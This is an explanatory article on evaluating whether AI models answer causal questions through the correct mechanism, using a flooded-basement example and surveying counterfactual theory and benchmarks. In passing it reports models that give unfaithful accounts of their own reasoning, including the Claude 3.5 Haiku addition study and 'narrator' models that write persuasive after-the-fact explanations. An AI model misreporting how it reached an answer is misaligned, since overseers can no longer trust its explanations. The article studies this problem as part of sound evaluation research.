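# Testing whether an AI model's answer rests on the right causal mechanism

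## What does it mean for a model to answer through the right causal mechanism?

Causal evaluation of AI models tests whether a model's answers about cause and effect depend on the facts of a case in the same way the outcome did. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce text. People ask them why a patient got worse, why a server crashed or whether another policy would have worked, and usually get an answer with an explanation. The answer may be correct and the explanation convincing even if the model reached the answer in a way unrelated to what happened. This matters most when the next case differs in some detail, because there is no reason to expect a model that ignored the causes to be right again.

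The causal mechanism in a case is the chain of dependencies by which a cause produces its effect. A wet basement can illustrate what getting the mechanism right involves.

### A flooded basement

A sump pit is a hole in a basement floor where groundwater collects, and a sump pump empties it. Suppose a pit holds 600 litres, and its pump runs on mains electricity, has no battery and can remove up to 40 litres a minute. The pit is empty when a 60-minute storm begins, and water flows in at a steady rate. The power fails during the storm and stays off until the storm ends, and 1,200 litres end up on the floor. Would the basement have flooded if the pump had had a battery?

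The standard way to get an answer is to write the basement down as a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and of unobserved background factors. In Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (2016), one variable is a direct cause of another exactly when it appears in the equation that assigns the other its value. The background factors are whatever the modeller chooses not to explain. Here they are the rate R at which water comes in (litres a minute), the state of the mains M (1 for on, 0 for off) and the owner's past decision D to buy a battery (1) or not (0). The remaining variables are the battery B, the pump's power supply P and the litres on the floor F:

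```
B = D
P = 1 if M = 1 or B = 1, otherwise 0
F = max(0, 60 × max(0, R − 40P) − 600)
```

The inner maximum is there because a pump cannot remove more water than arrives, and the outer one because the pit has to fill before the floor gets wet. The equations also have a direction, unlike those in ordinary algebra. Pouring 1,200 litres onto the floor from a hose would make F equal 1,200 without changing the rain or the mains. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) adds to the definition a probability distribution over the background factors, which is necessary when their values are unknown.

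The battery question is counterfactual, meaning it is about what would have happened in this same case if something had been different. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a procedure for answering such questions, with steps called abduction, action and prediction.

Abduction uses the evidence to recover the background factors. The mains was off and there was no battery, so P was 0 and the pump removed nothing. With 1,200 litres on the floor and 600 in the pit, the inflow was (1,200 + 600) / 60 = 30 litres a minute. Action then changes the model just enough to make the supposition true. It replaces the equation for B with B = 1, leaving the mains off and the rain as it was. Replacing an equation with a constant represents an intervention, which sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of what normally causes it. Prediction solves the altered equations with the recovered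 inflow. The pump now has power and 30 is below 40, so the floor stays dry.

The floor stays dry by a wide margin, because with the pump running the pit overflows within an hour only if more than 50 litres a minute come in. Abduction was easy here because the floor got wet during the power cut. If it had stayed dry, the inflow could have been anything from 0 to 10 litres a minute, and the reasoner would have had to use a range or a probability distribution in the other steps.

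The background factor can be less tangible than rain. In the textbook's example, a student called Joe has an exam score equal to 0.7 times the time he spends in a remedial programme, plus 0.4 times his homework, plus a remainder for everything else about him. All three measurements are in standard deviations above the average. Joe's values are 0.5 for the programme, 1 for homework and 1.5 for the exam, so his remainder is 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. If his homework value doubled to 2, his score would be 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9. The remainder stays the same because the student is still Joe. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, turned the same arithmetic into a task for small language models, which had to infer a hidden noise term from one observation and reuse it for a hypothetical one.

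Abduction is also the easiest step to leave out without anyone noticing. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives the example of a simulated robot that grasps an object from a different side. The object's later motion should change, but its mass and friction should not. A system that lets such properties change has produced "conditional generation with causal language attached". In the basement example, a system would make the equivalent mistake if it imagined an arbitrary storm and a pump with a battery, when the question was about the storm that brought 30 litres a minute.

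### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Association is about what can be inferred about one thing from seeing another, intervention is about what happens if somebody acts, and the counterfactual level is about what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already known. Bareinboim and colleagues pair these levels with seeing, doing and imagining. In ordinary speech, a question like "Does a battery help?" could belong to any of the three, and the answers can differ widely.

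Suppose a whole street of these basements faces the same storm with the mains out. Half the houses take in 30 litres a minute. The other half stand on lower ground and take in 60, which is more than a working pump can remove, so they end up with 600 litres on the floor even with power. Nine in ten battery owners live on the low ground, because people there have had floods before. An observer who looks only at houses with batteries will find that 90% of them flooded, and may conclude that batteries are close to useless. If someone fits a battery in every house before the storm, 50% of them will flood. The house with 1,200 litres on its floor must be on higher ground, because a low-lying house without power would have had 3,000 litres, so the chance that it would have flooded with a battery is zero.

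The gap between 50% and zero is the one people tend to miss, since both figures concern the effect of fitting a battery. The intervention figure, 50%, describes a population of houses. The counterfactual figure, zero, is about one house and is based on what happened there, which is evidence of what kind of house it is. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) gives an example in which a fire needs oxygen and a lit match, and two fair coins decide whether a room has each. Striking a match in a room picked at random starts a fire half the time. If we know that no fire is burning in the room, the chance drops to one third, because the lack of a fire is some evidence that oxygen is missing. If the second coin always copies the first, the experiment still gives one half, but the chance for a room without a fire is zero, because such a room never has oxygen. No experiment on rooms in general can give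 that last number. Calculating it requires the equations and the distribution of the background factors.

Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) states the general rule that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues proved a precise version, in which data from a lower level almost always fail to determine the answers at higher levels. Training on text resembles passive observation, but it doesn't necessarily limit a system to association, because text contains reports of experiments and descriptions of mechanisms. The basement question, for example, states the pump's capacity. The theorem does rule out reaching the dry-floor answer from correlations alone, so a model that answers reliably must be using some other information as well.

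Models sometimes answer at the wrong level. *CoBe*, a benchmark by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, has models rewrite short texts under a counterfactual change. It starts from an old pair of sentences about President Kennedy. If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did, since Kennedy is dead. But if Oswald was acting alone, Kennedy would have lived had Oswald not shot him. In one test story, an astronomer has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on the drive to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When asked to rewrite the story as if he had played the music, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the sky clear, even though music doesn't affect the weather. The same mistake in the basement example would be to reason that, since the floor was wet, the storm must have been fiercer if the pump had a battery.

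### What makes a causal explanation correct

Why the floor got wet is a further question, and philosophers differ over how much a correct answer must contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out James Woodward's interventionist view, on which an explanation needs a true generalisation linking cause to effect, along with the conditions that held in the case. Together they must yield the outcome and show how it would have differed under other conditions. The generalisation counts as causal only if some intervention on the cause would change the effect. With R at 30 and P at 0, the equation for F passes because it gives the 1,200 litres, as well as the 1,500 that a storm of 35 litres a minute would have left. The colour of the pump does not belong in the explanation because repainting the pump would not change the outcome. For Woodward,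 the generalisation must hold under some range of interventions but need not be a law of nature, and a wider range generally lets the explanation answer more questions. The basement equation would presumably fail if the water rose far enough to submerge the motor.

David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* (1986) asks for less. To explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, meaning the events on which it depends directly or step by step. One event depends on another if it would not have occurred without the other, an idea at the root of the theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). In Lewis's example, an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver all contribute to a car crash. People who each name a different one as "the" cause may agree entirely about the history and differ only over which part deserves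 attention. For Lewis, an explanation can go wrong by being false or by giving too little information, but very little is needed to say something informative. A doctor who says that opium brings sleep because of its "dormitive virtue" has at least ruled out that the merchants sell an inert powder and slip the patient a real sedative.

For Lewis, "the power went out" therefore explains the flood, though not in much detail. For Woodward, it is incomplete until we can also tell how a lighter storm or a larger pit would have changed the outcome. "The pump was too small" fails for both, since a larger pump without electricity would have removed no water. Woodward's requirement is more useful for grading a model's explanation because it turns the explanation into predictions that can turn out false. But on Lewis's view, a true explanation is no worse for citing a different part of the causal history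 from the one the grader had in mind. On either view, a correct explanation has to be true of the mechanism that produced the outcome in that particular case.

People seem to want to know the mechanism as well as the dependable link. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* (Vasil and Lombrozo, 2022) begins with Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the Vienna General Hospital in the nineteenth century. About 10% of the women who gave birth in its First Clinic died of puerperal fever, against less than 4% in the Second. Expectant mothers begged for the Second Clinic, so they evidently believed that the clinic made a difference, but nobody could explain why it did. Semmelweis found that doctors in the First Clinic came to deliveries from autopsies with matter from the corpses on their hands, while the midwives in the Second did not.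 Once he made hand-washing a rule, cases fell. Knowing the mechanism also let him infer something he couldn't infer from the death rates alone, that moving a woman to the other building would not protect her if the same doctors moved too and kept their routines.

To test whether people rely on mechanism more when judging explanations than when judging bare causal claims, the two psychologists invented links that nobody would have an opinion about, such as one between raising twins and noticing an approaching tsunami early. Participants saw a table of survey data and, in some conditions, a story about how the link might work (parents of twins get practice at spotting small differences). In the second experiment, with 251 participants and a nine-point scale, a strong correlation instead of none raised ratings of causal strength from 2.6 to 7.5, but ratings of the matching explanation only from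 2.8 to 5.7. The story raised ratings of explanations more, by about 1.0 point compared with 0.4 for causal claims. An earlier experiment had found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

In that experiment, a vague remark that raising twins might somehow sharpen a person's perception increased the rating by about 0.7 points by itself, and the full story did not increase it significantly more. The participants rewarded a plausible explanation, one that a reader finds coherent and believable, whether or not it was correct. This should worry anyone who grades explanations by how good they seem.

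### Three things that can be right or wrong

When a model replies to the battery question, its answer is right if the floor would indeed have stayed dry. Its explanation is open to two separate checks. As an account of the world, it is right if it describes how the basement flooded and what a battery would have changed. As an account of the model, it is right if it reports what in fact led the model to its answer, and researchers then call the explanation faithful. The table gives five ways the exchange might go, stipulating in each what the model did inside. (Finding that out for a real model takes tests of faithfulness, which are a subject of their own.)

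| What led the model to its answer | What it wrote | Answer | As an account of the flood | As an account of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It worked out an inflow of 30 litres a minute and compared that with 40 | That calculation; dry | Right | Right | Right |
| It had often met the claim that backup batteries prevent floods | The same calculation; dry | Right | Right | Wrong |
| It took the 1,200 litres on the floor for all the water that came in, which makes 20 litres a minute | That calculation; dry | Right | Wrong | Right |
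| It held the wet floor fixed and inferred a fiercer storm | A correct account of how the power cut caused the flood; still wet | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| It assumed that no pump can cope with a storm that floods a basement | That assumption; still wet | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The model that repeats what it has seen about batteries and then presents a calculation is a narrator, meaning that it reaches an answer by some other route and then writes a causal story to fit. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, describes narrators in research that uses language models to predict and explain people's choices. A system can score highly on both prediction and explanation by predicting well and then giving a persuasive account, without having identified why anyone chose anything.

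*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the internal steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but the explanation left out the lookup table, so it did not accurately describe what the model had done.

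An explanation can also be faithful but wrong about the world, because a model that reasons badly may report its bad reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues say that a faithful chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer) need not be sound. But they then list soundness among conditions that they call jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. It seems better to keep faithfulness and soundness separate, since otherwise an accurate report of a mistake would count as unfaithful. Wang similarly says that a reasoning trace may accurately reflect the model's own computation and still miss what produced the human decision it is supposed to explain.

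In practice, the correctness of a model's answers is also a poor guide to the faithfulness of its written reasoning, and vice versa. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compared scores for the unfaithfulness of models' written reasoning with the correctness of their answers and found no consistently clear association across datasets and models.

The model that mistook the water on the floor for all the water that came in made an error that is hard to detect. It left out the pit, but for any pump capacity c, its method and the correct one leave the same amount on the floor, 1,200 − 60c litres, or none once c reaches 20. Questions about bigger or smaller pumps will therefore never expose the error. Someone would have to ask about the pit. If the pit had held only 300 litres, the storm would have left 1,500 on the floor, but the model's answer would still be 1,200.

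## Why does a correct answer not show which mechanism was used?

Models often reach the right answer through a wrong mechanism, as the one that left out the pit did, because an outcome usually fits more than one mechanism. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, which means that the evidence is consistent with more than one explanation.

### One flood, several mechanisms

On their own, the 1,200 litres on the floor fit several explanations. The power cut accounts for them if 30 litres a minute came in and the pump removed nothing. But the pump may have run for the whole hour and been overwhelmed by the storm. With an inflow of 70 litres a minute, that also gives (70 − 40) × 60 − 600 = 1,200 litres. A half-blocked pump that removed 20 litres a minute while 50 came in would leave the same amount. Any inflow that exceeds the pumping rate by 30 litres a minute gives the same result,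 so measuring the puddle more exactly would not rule out any of these explanations.

| Account | Inflow (litres a minute) | Pumped out (litres a minute) | On the floor | On the floor with a battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The power cut stopped the pump | 30 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 |
| The pump ran half-blocked | 50 | 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| The storm overwhelmed the pump | 70 | 40 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The story mentions the power cut, which rules out both rival explanations, but a model might overlook it. If the model decided instead that the pump was overwhelmed, its explanation would still reproduce the outcome to the litre, and a tester who checked only the outcome would not notice the mistake. The battery question would expose it, since a battery doesn't help a pump that already has power. But that question would not distinguish the overwhelmed pump from the half-blocked one. A model can also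 answer "dry" without any explanation of this flood, since there are only two possible answers and a random guess is right half the time.

Unlike the homeowner trying to find out what made the floor wet, the tester wrote the case and already knows the mechanism. The tester doesn't know how the model reached its answer, and the model could have reached it without using any causal mechanism.

### Remembering the answer

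A model may have read the answer in its training text. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models often get causal questions right, despite never intervening in anything, because the text they learn from already contains causal facts. For example, somebody once measured temperatures at different altitudes, and an encyclopaedia now reports that it gets colder as one climbs. A model can repeat this without comparing any temperatures itself.

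Zečević and colleagues' other example is the well-known correlation of 0.79 between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. The figures alone don't show whether handing out chocolate would produce more laureates. A text stating that national wealth drives both would answer that question, but to a language model the text is just more observed data. Formally, the figures come from one structural causal model and the text comes from a second, which includes the first model's causal graph (the diagram of which variables directly affect which) as a variable. Zečević and colleagues conjectured that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when its training data contained the relevant causal fact, and they called such models causal parrots.

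Tests by Zečević and colleagues, on models that are now several generations old, gave some support to the idea that a right answer can mean very little. One set of 20 questions described chains, such as A causing B and B causing C, and asked whether one member caused another. After seeing one worked example, the model Luminous scored 75%, the same as answering "yes" every time. But GPT-4, without any worked examples, correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". No training text can have stated those facts. At most, GPT-4 had learned the general pattern that causes chain together, and it is hard to see what would count as reasoning if using a general pattern counts as parroting. Zečević and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no practical way to check the parts of their conjecture that concern training data. The conjecture looks too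 strong as they stated it, though recall clearly explains some successes.

Better evidence of recall came two years later. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested whether models such as GPT-4 had memorised the published causal graphs that researchers commonly use as benchmarks. In one test they gave the model a graph's name and variables and asked for the links. They scored the reply from 0 to 1, where a high score means that most of the proposed links are right and few are missing. The model scored 1 on three small graphs (Asia, Cancer and Earthquake) and between 0.36 and 0.49 on three larger ones.

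A perfect score on a small graph does not by itself prove memorisation, since anyone who knows a little about smoking could draw much of a graph about cancer. Another of their tests is harder to explain away. Given only the name "Alarm" or "Child", the model listed the graph's variables with a score of 1, and no amount of reasoning about the word "Alarm" would produce a particular researcher's list. (The scores were erratic, though. For Child, the score fell to 0.11 when the prompt already contained a quarter of the variables.)

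The researchers then repeated the tests on four graphs from recent scientific papers. Given the name and the variables but no links, the model scored 0 on all four. It still knew something about the subjects, because when the researchers built up the Alzheimer's graph by asking about one variable after another, it scored 0.54, against 0.93 for the similarly sized Asia graph. This gap presumably comes partly from memorisation and partly from the difficulty of the new graph, on which the five experts who drew it up disagreed considerably. The four graphs have now been public for years, so they are no longer safe for testing new models either.

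One can reply that people recall causal knowledge too. Hardly anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer has looked at the data. Zečević and colleagues themselves note that people recall the link between altitude and temperature rather than consult measurements. In *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024) consider stored knowledge necessary but not sufficient for causal reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues point out that even a model that only memorises could save a scientist time by filling in the known links.

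The reply is right about general facts. A model needs the fact that an electric pump requires electricity, and it doesn't matter whether it learned this from a manual or from a flood. It still has to combine that fact with the particulars of the case, in which water came in at 30 litres a minute and the pump could have removed 40. A model that recalls that batteries prevent floods has recalled the conclusion instead, and can answer without using the particulars. It will be right about this basement but wrong about one that takes in 70 litres a minute, which is more than the pump can remove. A model should therefore be faulted only for recalling a conclusion it should have worked out. Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction when they suggest that a person asked about altitude may do more than remember the direction of the link, for instance by imagining a climb and asking what would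 happen to the temperature.

### Familiar words and lucky errors

A model can also get the right answer from the wording of a question. Yang and colleagues collected 39 datasets and tasks for testing causal reasoning and found that models could probably solve many of them by retrieving knowledge or matching words. One item is a news report about a food factory that suspended a worker, who came back minutes later with a gun, killed two women and injured another colleague. The question is whether "suspended" and "injuring" are causally related. The correct answer is "yes", but a model that tends to assume a causal link between any two events in a story would also answer "yes". The review also cites an experiment in which models did worse on questions about feeding an animal when "cats" was replaced with "pets". The less precise word should matter much more to a system that relies on which words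 usually occur together than to one that is reasoning about animals and food.

Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, showed that such a cue can be as crude as the order in which a sentence mentions two events. They trained Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on statements that gave only the order of numbered events in time, such as "X preceded Y", which does not imply that X caused Y. In the hidden causal graph behind the statements, some earlier events did cause later ones, and the researchers asked the model about those pairs. It picked the true link 93% of the time when the test sentence mentioned the events in the same order as the training sentences ("X causes Y"), but only 2% of the time when the order was reversed ("Y is caused by X"). When the researchers varied the order of mention in training, the model instead took whichever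 event happened earlier to be the cause.

In the basement story, the power cut happens before the floor gets wet, and the story mentions it first. A model with either habit would correctly name the power cut as the cause. Newer models may not share Llama 2's habits, but a test made of ordinary stories would not reveal whether they do, because stories usually put causes before effects.

Errors can also cancel. The model that omitted the pit left out the same 600 litres twice, once when it calculated the inflow and once when it predicted the water on the floor, so its answers about pumps were correct. The only way to find out how often this happens, for example in answers to physics problems, is to check the working line by line.

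There is some evidence that models can get good results while giving the wrong reason. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), language models chose actions in compiler optimisation and explained why those actions should work. Compiler optimisation means improving how a compiler translates a program into machine instructions. The hardware determined whether an action succeeded, and an explanation counted as grounded if the mechanism it named matched the measured changes. The actions scored 31 percentage points higher than the explanations. When the models tuned the settings of a learning algorithm, where the relevant causes were easier to observe, the explanations scored 30 points higher than the actions. The 61-point swing between the tasks has a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91, so its size is very uncertain, and the comparison covers only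 two tasks. A wrong explanation also doesn't prove that the model used the wrong mechanism, since the explanation may not describe what the model did. Still, the compiler results show that success alone is poor evidence that the model can identify the mechanism behind it.

### What records of outcomes cannot settle

One correct answer proves little about which mechanism a model used. Whether ten thousand correct answers would prove much more depends on the kind of questions asked, and two mathematical results show why.

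The first is the causal hierarchy theorem, a result by Bareinboim and colleagues that data from a lower level almost never settle every question at a higher one. It assumes finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, no loops in which a variable affects itself, and a reasoner who has complete data at one level but knows nothing else about the mechanism. "Almost never" means that a structural causal model picked at random has zero probability of being one in which the lower level settles every question above it. Such models do exist, for example some in which the relations between variables are deterministic. In all other models, some higher-level questions can't be answered from the lower-level data, though others may be.

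Their example of a patient called S shows the gap between interventions and counterfactuals. Suppose a perfect trial finds that half the patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it. The treatment may do nothing, with half the patients bound to recover and half bound to die. Or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. Both possibilities produce the same trial results, however many people take part, so the trial can't show whether S, who took the treatment and died, would have survived without it. S would have died anyway if the treatment does nothing, but would certainly have survived without it if it saves half the patients and kills the other half.

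Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku (2026), in *Counterfactual World Models*, prove a related limit for world models, systems that learn to predict the outcomes of actions. Each record in the training data contains one action and its outcome. Suppose the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely whichever of two actions the system takes. In one possible world, an event that gives u under one action would also have given u under the other, while in a second world it would have given 1 − u. After an outcome of 0.9, the correct counterfactual is 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second. No number of records can distinguish the two worlds, because no event happens under both actions.

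More sophisticated models have the same problem. Some generative models produce outcomes by feeding random noise through a function. One could work out which noise would have produced the observed outcome and feed it through again with a different action, which looks just like abduction, action and prediction. But the three researchers prove that one can relabel the noise separately for each action in a way that changes the counterfactuals without changing any prediction about what actually happens. The result holds whenever such a relabelling exists, as it does for any continuous noise. It does not apply if the outcome involves no chance.

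What resolves the ambiguity is an assumption about how the hidden factor works. *Counterfactual World Models* uses the example of a boat in an unseen current. If the boat ended up three metres east of where the model expected, one can take the model's prediction for another heading and add the same three metres:

```
counterfactual outcome = observed outcome
                         + prediction for the other action
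                         − prediction for the action taken
```

The correction is exact if the current pushes the boat equally whatever its heading, and nearly exact over short times if the engine and current act as separate forces. In four simulated environments, the models explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes without the correction and 86–96% with it, with no retraining. The correction can fail when the hidden factor changes the strength of the action, as when a worn motor delivers only a fraction of the commanded power.

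In the basement example, more rain never means less water on the floor, whether or not the pump works. So the house that floods worst when no house has a pump will still flood at least as badly as its neighbours when they all have one. *Counterfactual World Models* lists this sort of ordering among the assumptions that make counterfactuals answerable. We know the ordering holds here from how pits and pumps work, and flood records could not have confirmed it.

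Neither theorem rules out correct counterfactual answers from a language model, because its input also includes text about mechanisms. The theorems matter for testing because a system could predict every ordinary flood perfectly and still be wrong about the effect a battery would have had.

### What good decisions under change reveal

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a more encouraging result about agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. It measures an agent's failures by regret, the amount by which the agent's expected result falls short of the best possible one. If regret stays low under a large enough set of changes, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. The reconstruction is exact when regret is zero, and for small regret its error grows in proportion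 to the regret.

The proof finds the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the owner of the basement must decide before the storm whether to carry a carpet upstairs. The effort of carrying it is worth 20 dollars and a soaked carpet means a loss of 100, so moving it is worthwhile when the chance of a flood exceeds 20%. A tester tells an agent that the power will fail with some probability, then gradually raises that probability. With 30 litres a minute coming in, an agent that has the mechanism right will start moving the carpet at 20%. An agent that believes the pump will be overwhelmed will move it even if the power is certain to stay on. If an agent switches only at 40%, it is treating a power cut as causing a flood half the time. Richens and Everitt do this with mixtures of changes to every relevant variable, and the switching points together give both the causal links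 and their probabilities.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The decision must not affect the part of the environment on which the result depends (moving a carpet doesn't change the rain), although Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this condition. The best decision must depend on the environment, since otherwise an agent could do the same thing every time and learn nothing. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except finely balanced ones in which a variable has no effect on the average result, and it recovers only variables that influence the result. Most importantly, the agent must do well under all mixtures of local changes, which act on one variable regardless of the values of the others. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that cope with fewer changes still reveal some causal knowledge, but a less complete model. Weak causal links also become impossible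 to recover as regret rises.

Together, the three theorems support testing by changing the case rather than adding more cases of the same kind. Changes to the power, the pit and the rain can reveal a causal model that no number of ordinary floods would. But the model that Richens and Everitt reconstruct supports answers to questions about interventions, and by the causal hierarchy theorem that is generally not enough to answer questions about counterfactuals. Two doctors with opposite views about S's treatment would make equally good decisions in every trial and every ward, as long as nothing altered the hidden difference between patients. Telling them apart requires asking about S. A hospital could not check the answer, but whoever wrote the test case can, because they also wrote its equations.

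A real test also contains a few dozen variations at best, far fewer than the theorem requires. Each variation rules out only the rival mechanisms that would have produced a different answer, so the choice of variations matters more than their number. How much confidence several passes justify depends on which rivals remain. Even passing every possible variation would show only that an agent's decisions contain the information in a causal model. The agent might store that information as equations or as an enormous table listing the right decision for each change.

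## How is a scenario varied so that rival mechanisms give different answers?

A tester can work out in advance whether a variation will tell two mechanisms apart by comparing the answers they imply. If those answers differ, a model whose answers follow the wrong mechanism will get the varied scenario wrong.

### Predictions for the flooded basement

In the basement example, a power cut stopped the pump while 30 litres of water a minute came in. On the rival account, the pump ran for the whole hour, but 70 litres a minute came in, which was more than it could remove. Both accounts predict 1,200 litres on the floor. The table shows how many litres each predicts after a single change.

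| Kind of variation | Change to the basement | Power cut stopped the pump | Storm overwhelmed the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an intermediate step | The pump has a battery | 0 | 1,200 |
| Changing a true cause | Half as much rain | 300 | 0 |
| Changing an irrelevant detail | New wall paint | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Removing a plausible but inactive cause | A pump that can remove 80 litres a minute | 1,200 | 0 |
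| Changing a rule of the world | Pumps need no electricity | 0 | 1,200 |
| Changing a true cause | A pit that holds 1,200 litres | 600 | 600 |

The battery separates the two accounts because the pump had power in one but not in the other. Halving the rain separates them because it keeps the pit from overflowing only if the pump works. Without a pump, 15 litres a minute still add up to 900 in an hour, 300 more than the pit can hold. With a working pump, the inflow drops from 70 litres a minute to 35, below the 40 the pump can remove.

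Paint appears in neither set of equations, so neither prediction changes. A model that gives a different answer after the repainting has made a mistake, but one that still answers 1,200 litres may be using either account.

A variation can change the right answer without distinguishing between rival mechanisms. Both accounts predict that the larger pit leaves 600 litres on the floor, because in both, 1,800 litres more flow in than the pump removes. The same variation does expose a model that left out the pit, because that model would still predict 1,200 litres. Whether a variation is useful therefore depends on which rival the tester wants to rule out.

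Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a procedure in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three digits, in which the colour of the ink varied with the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the classifiers disagreed with the answer based on shape for 26% of the edits, as often as labels based on colour did.

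The procedure for finding out what a classifier responds to starts with a list of candidate mechanisms that fit the unedited pictures. It picks an edit for which the candidates predict different results, discards those that predicted the wrong one, and repeats until no allowed edit separates those that remain. On average, this took 13.6 edits per picture. Two variations are enough to separate the three accounts of the flood, first adding a battery and then unblocking the pump. Unblocking the pump keeps the floor dry if the pump was half-blocked but not if it was overwhelmed.

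The guarantee holds only if the true mechanism is on the list of candidates. When a classifier bypassed a component that every candidate relied on, the procedure could certify a wrong answer without warning. Twenty more edits, chosen at random, refuted 69% of the certificates at risk. Testers of language models would be wise to add some variations like these, which don't target any known rival.

Recent models can often design a variation for which rival mechanisms give different answers. One task in *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026), a benchmark of small systems of on/off variables, gave the model a correct set of equations. The model had to write a different set that fitted the same data, and name an intervention for which the two sets would give different results. In the harder version, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 95% of 100 problems, but it solved only 11% of the matching problems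 in which it had to find the equations itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 84% on the first task and 62% on the second. The rivals were mostly small edits of the supplied equations, and Batzoglou kept only problems for which a suitable intervention on one variable existed. Still, a model could probably help a tester who already knows the right mechanism to write the variations.

### What each kind of change tests

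Changing an irrelevant detail tests whether the model depends on wording. *Caliper* (2026) replaces variable names with placeholders such as X1 and X2, while keeping the causal structure and the right answer the same. The test is fair if the story states the mechanism. But if a question relies on the reader knowing that pumps need electricity, replacing "pump" and "electricity" removes a fact the model needs, so a lower score no longer shows that the model was matching words. *Caliper* replaces every noun in benchmarks that don't label their variables, so this problem may well affect some of its items. *Compared to What?* (2026) makes the more general point that an edit to a text always changes some wording along with the variable it targets.

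Changing the true cause tests whether the model's answer depends on that cause at all, and blocking an intermediate step tests whether the answer depends on the cause through the right mechanism. Suppose a model has learned that power cuts lead to floods, but not that they do so by stopping a pump. It will correctly predict a dry floor if the power stays on, but it will wrongly predict a flood if the power fails and the pump has a battery.

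Removing a plausible but inactive cause, such as the pump's small size in the basement scenario, exposes a model that picks whichever cause sounds likely. But removing one cause at a time can't always show which cause produced the outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Jim, whose enemies stab him and poison him. The knife kills him before the poison takes effect, but if either the stabbing or the poison were removed, he would still die from the other.

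The framework handles this with a definition of causation from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which lets us keep other facts as they actually were. If we hold fixed that the poison never took effect, removing the stabbing saves Jim, so the stabbing counts as the cause. A test story with a backup cause needs the same treatment. If the basement pump had also had a burnt-out motor, the floor would have flooded with or without a battery, and the battery question would no longer distinguish between the rival mechanisms.

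Reversing the causal structure means swapping cause and effect while keeping the events and most of the words. In a reversed basement story, the storm overwhelms the pump, water reaches the fuse box and the power fails. A battery would not have kept the floor dry, because the floor was already wet when the power failed. A model that merely associates power cuts, floods and batteries will answer "dry" for both stories.

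A test can also keep the story fixed and change what the question is about. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that describe the same study and evidence but ask about different causal claims. In one pair, the evidence supports an assumption about sixth-grade mathematics results but has no bearing on ninth-grade ones. A model that reacts only to how favourable the evidence sounds will give both prompts the same label, so the pair counts as correct only if the label changes. Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, give another reason to score related answers together. To judge whether a cause was necessary, a model must be right both about what happened and about what would have happened without the cause. A model can answer half of the individual questions correctly without ever getting both right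 in the same case.

Changing a rule of the world tests whether the model can set aside what it has learned. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 add numbers in base 9, where 27 plus 62 makes 100 instead of 89. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out that such tasks are not counterfactual questions in Pearl's sense, because the model can apply the new rule directly without inferring a hidden fact from what happened. They make a similar objection to CounterBench, a benchmark of yes/no questions that gives the model the full causal graph.

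### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) uses a four-step construction to combine reversed structures with a train-test split that penalises a model for matching words.

1. Choose three events and the causal structure that connects them. The monsoon season, for example, increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams.
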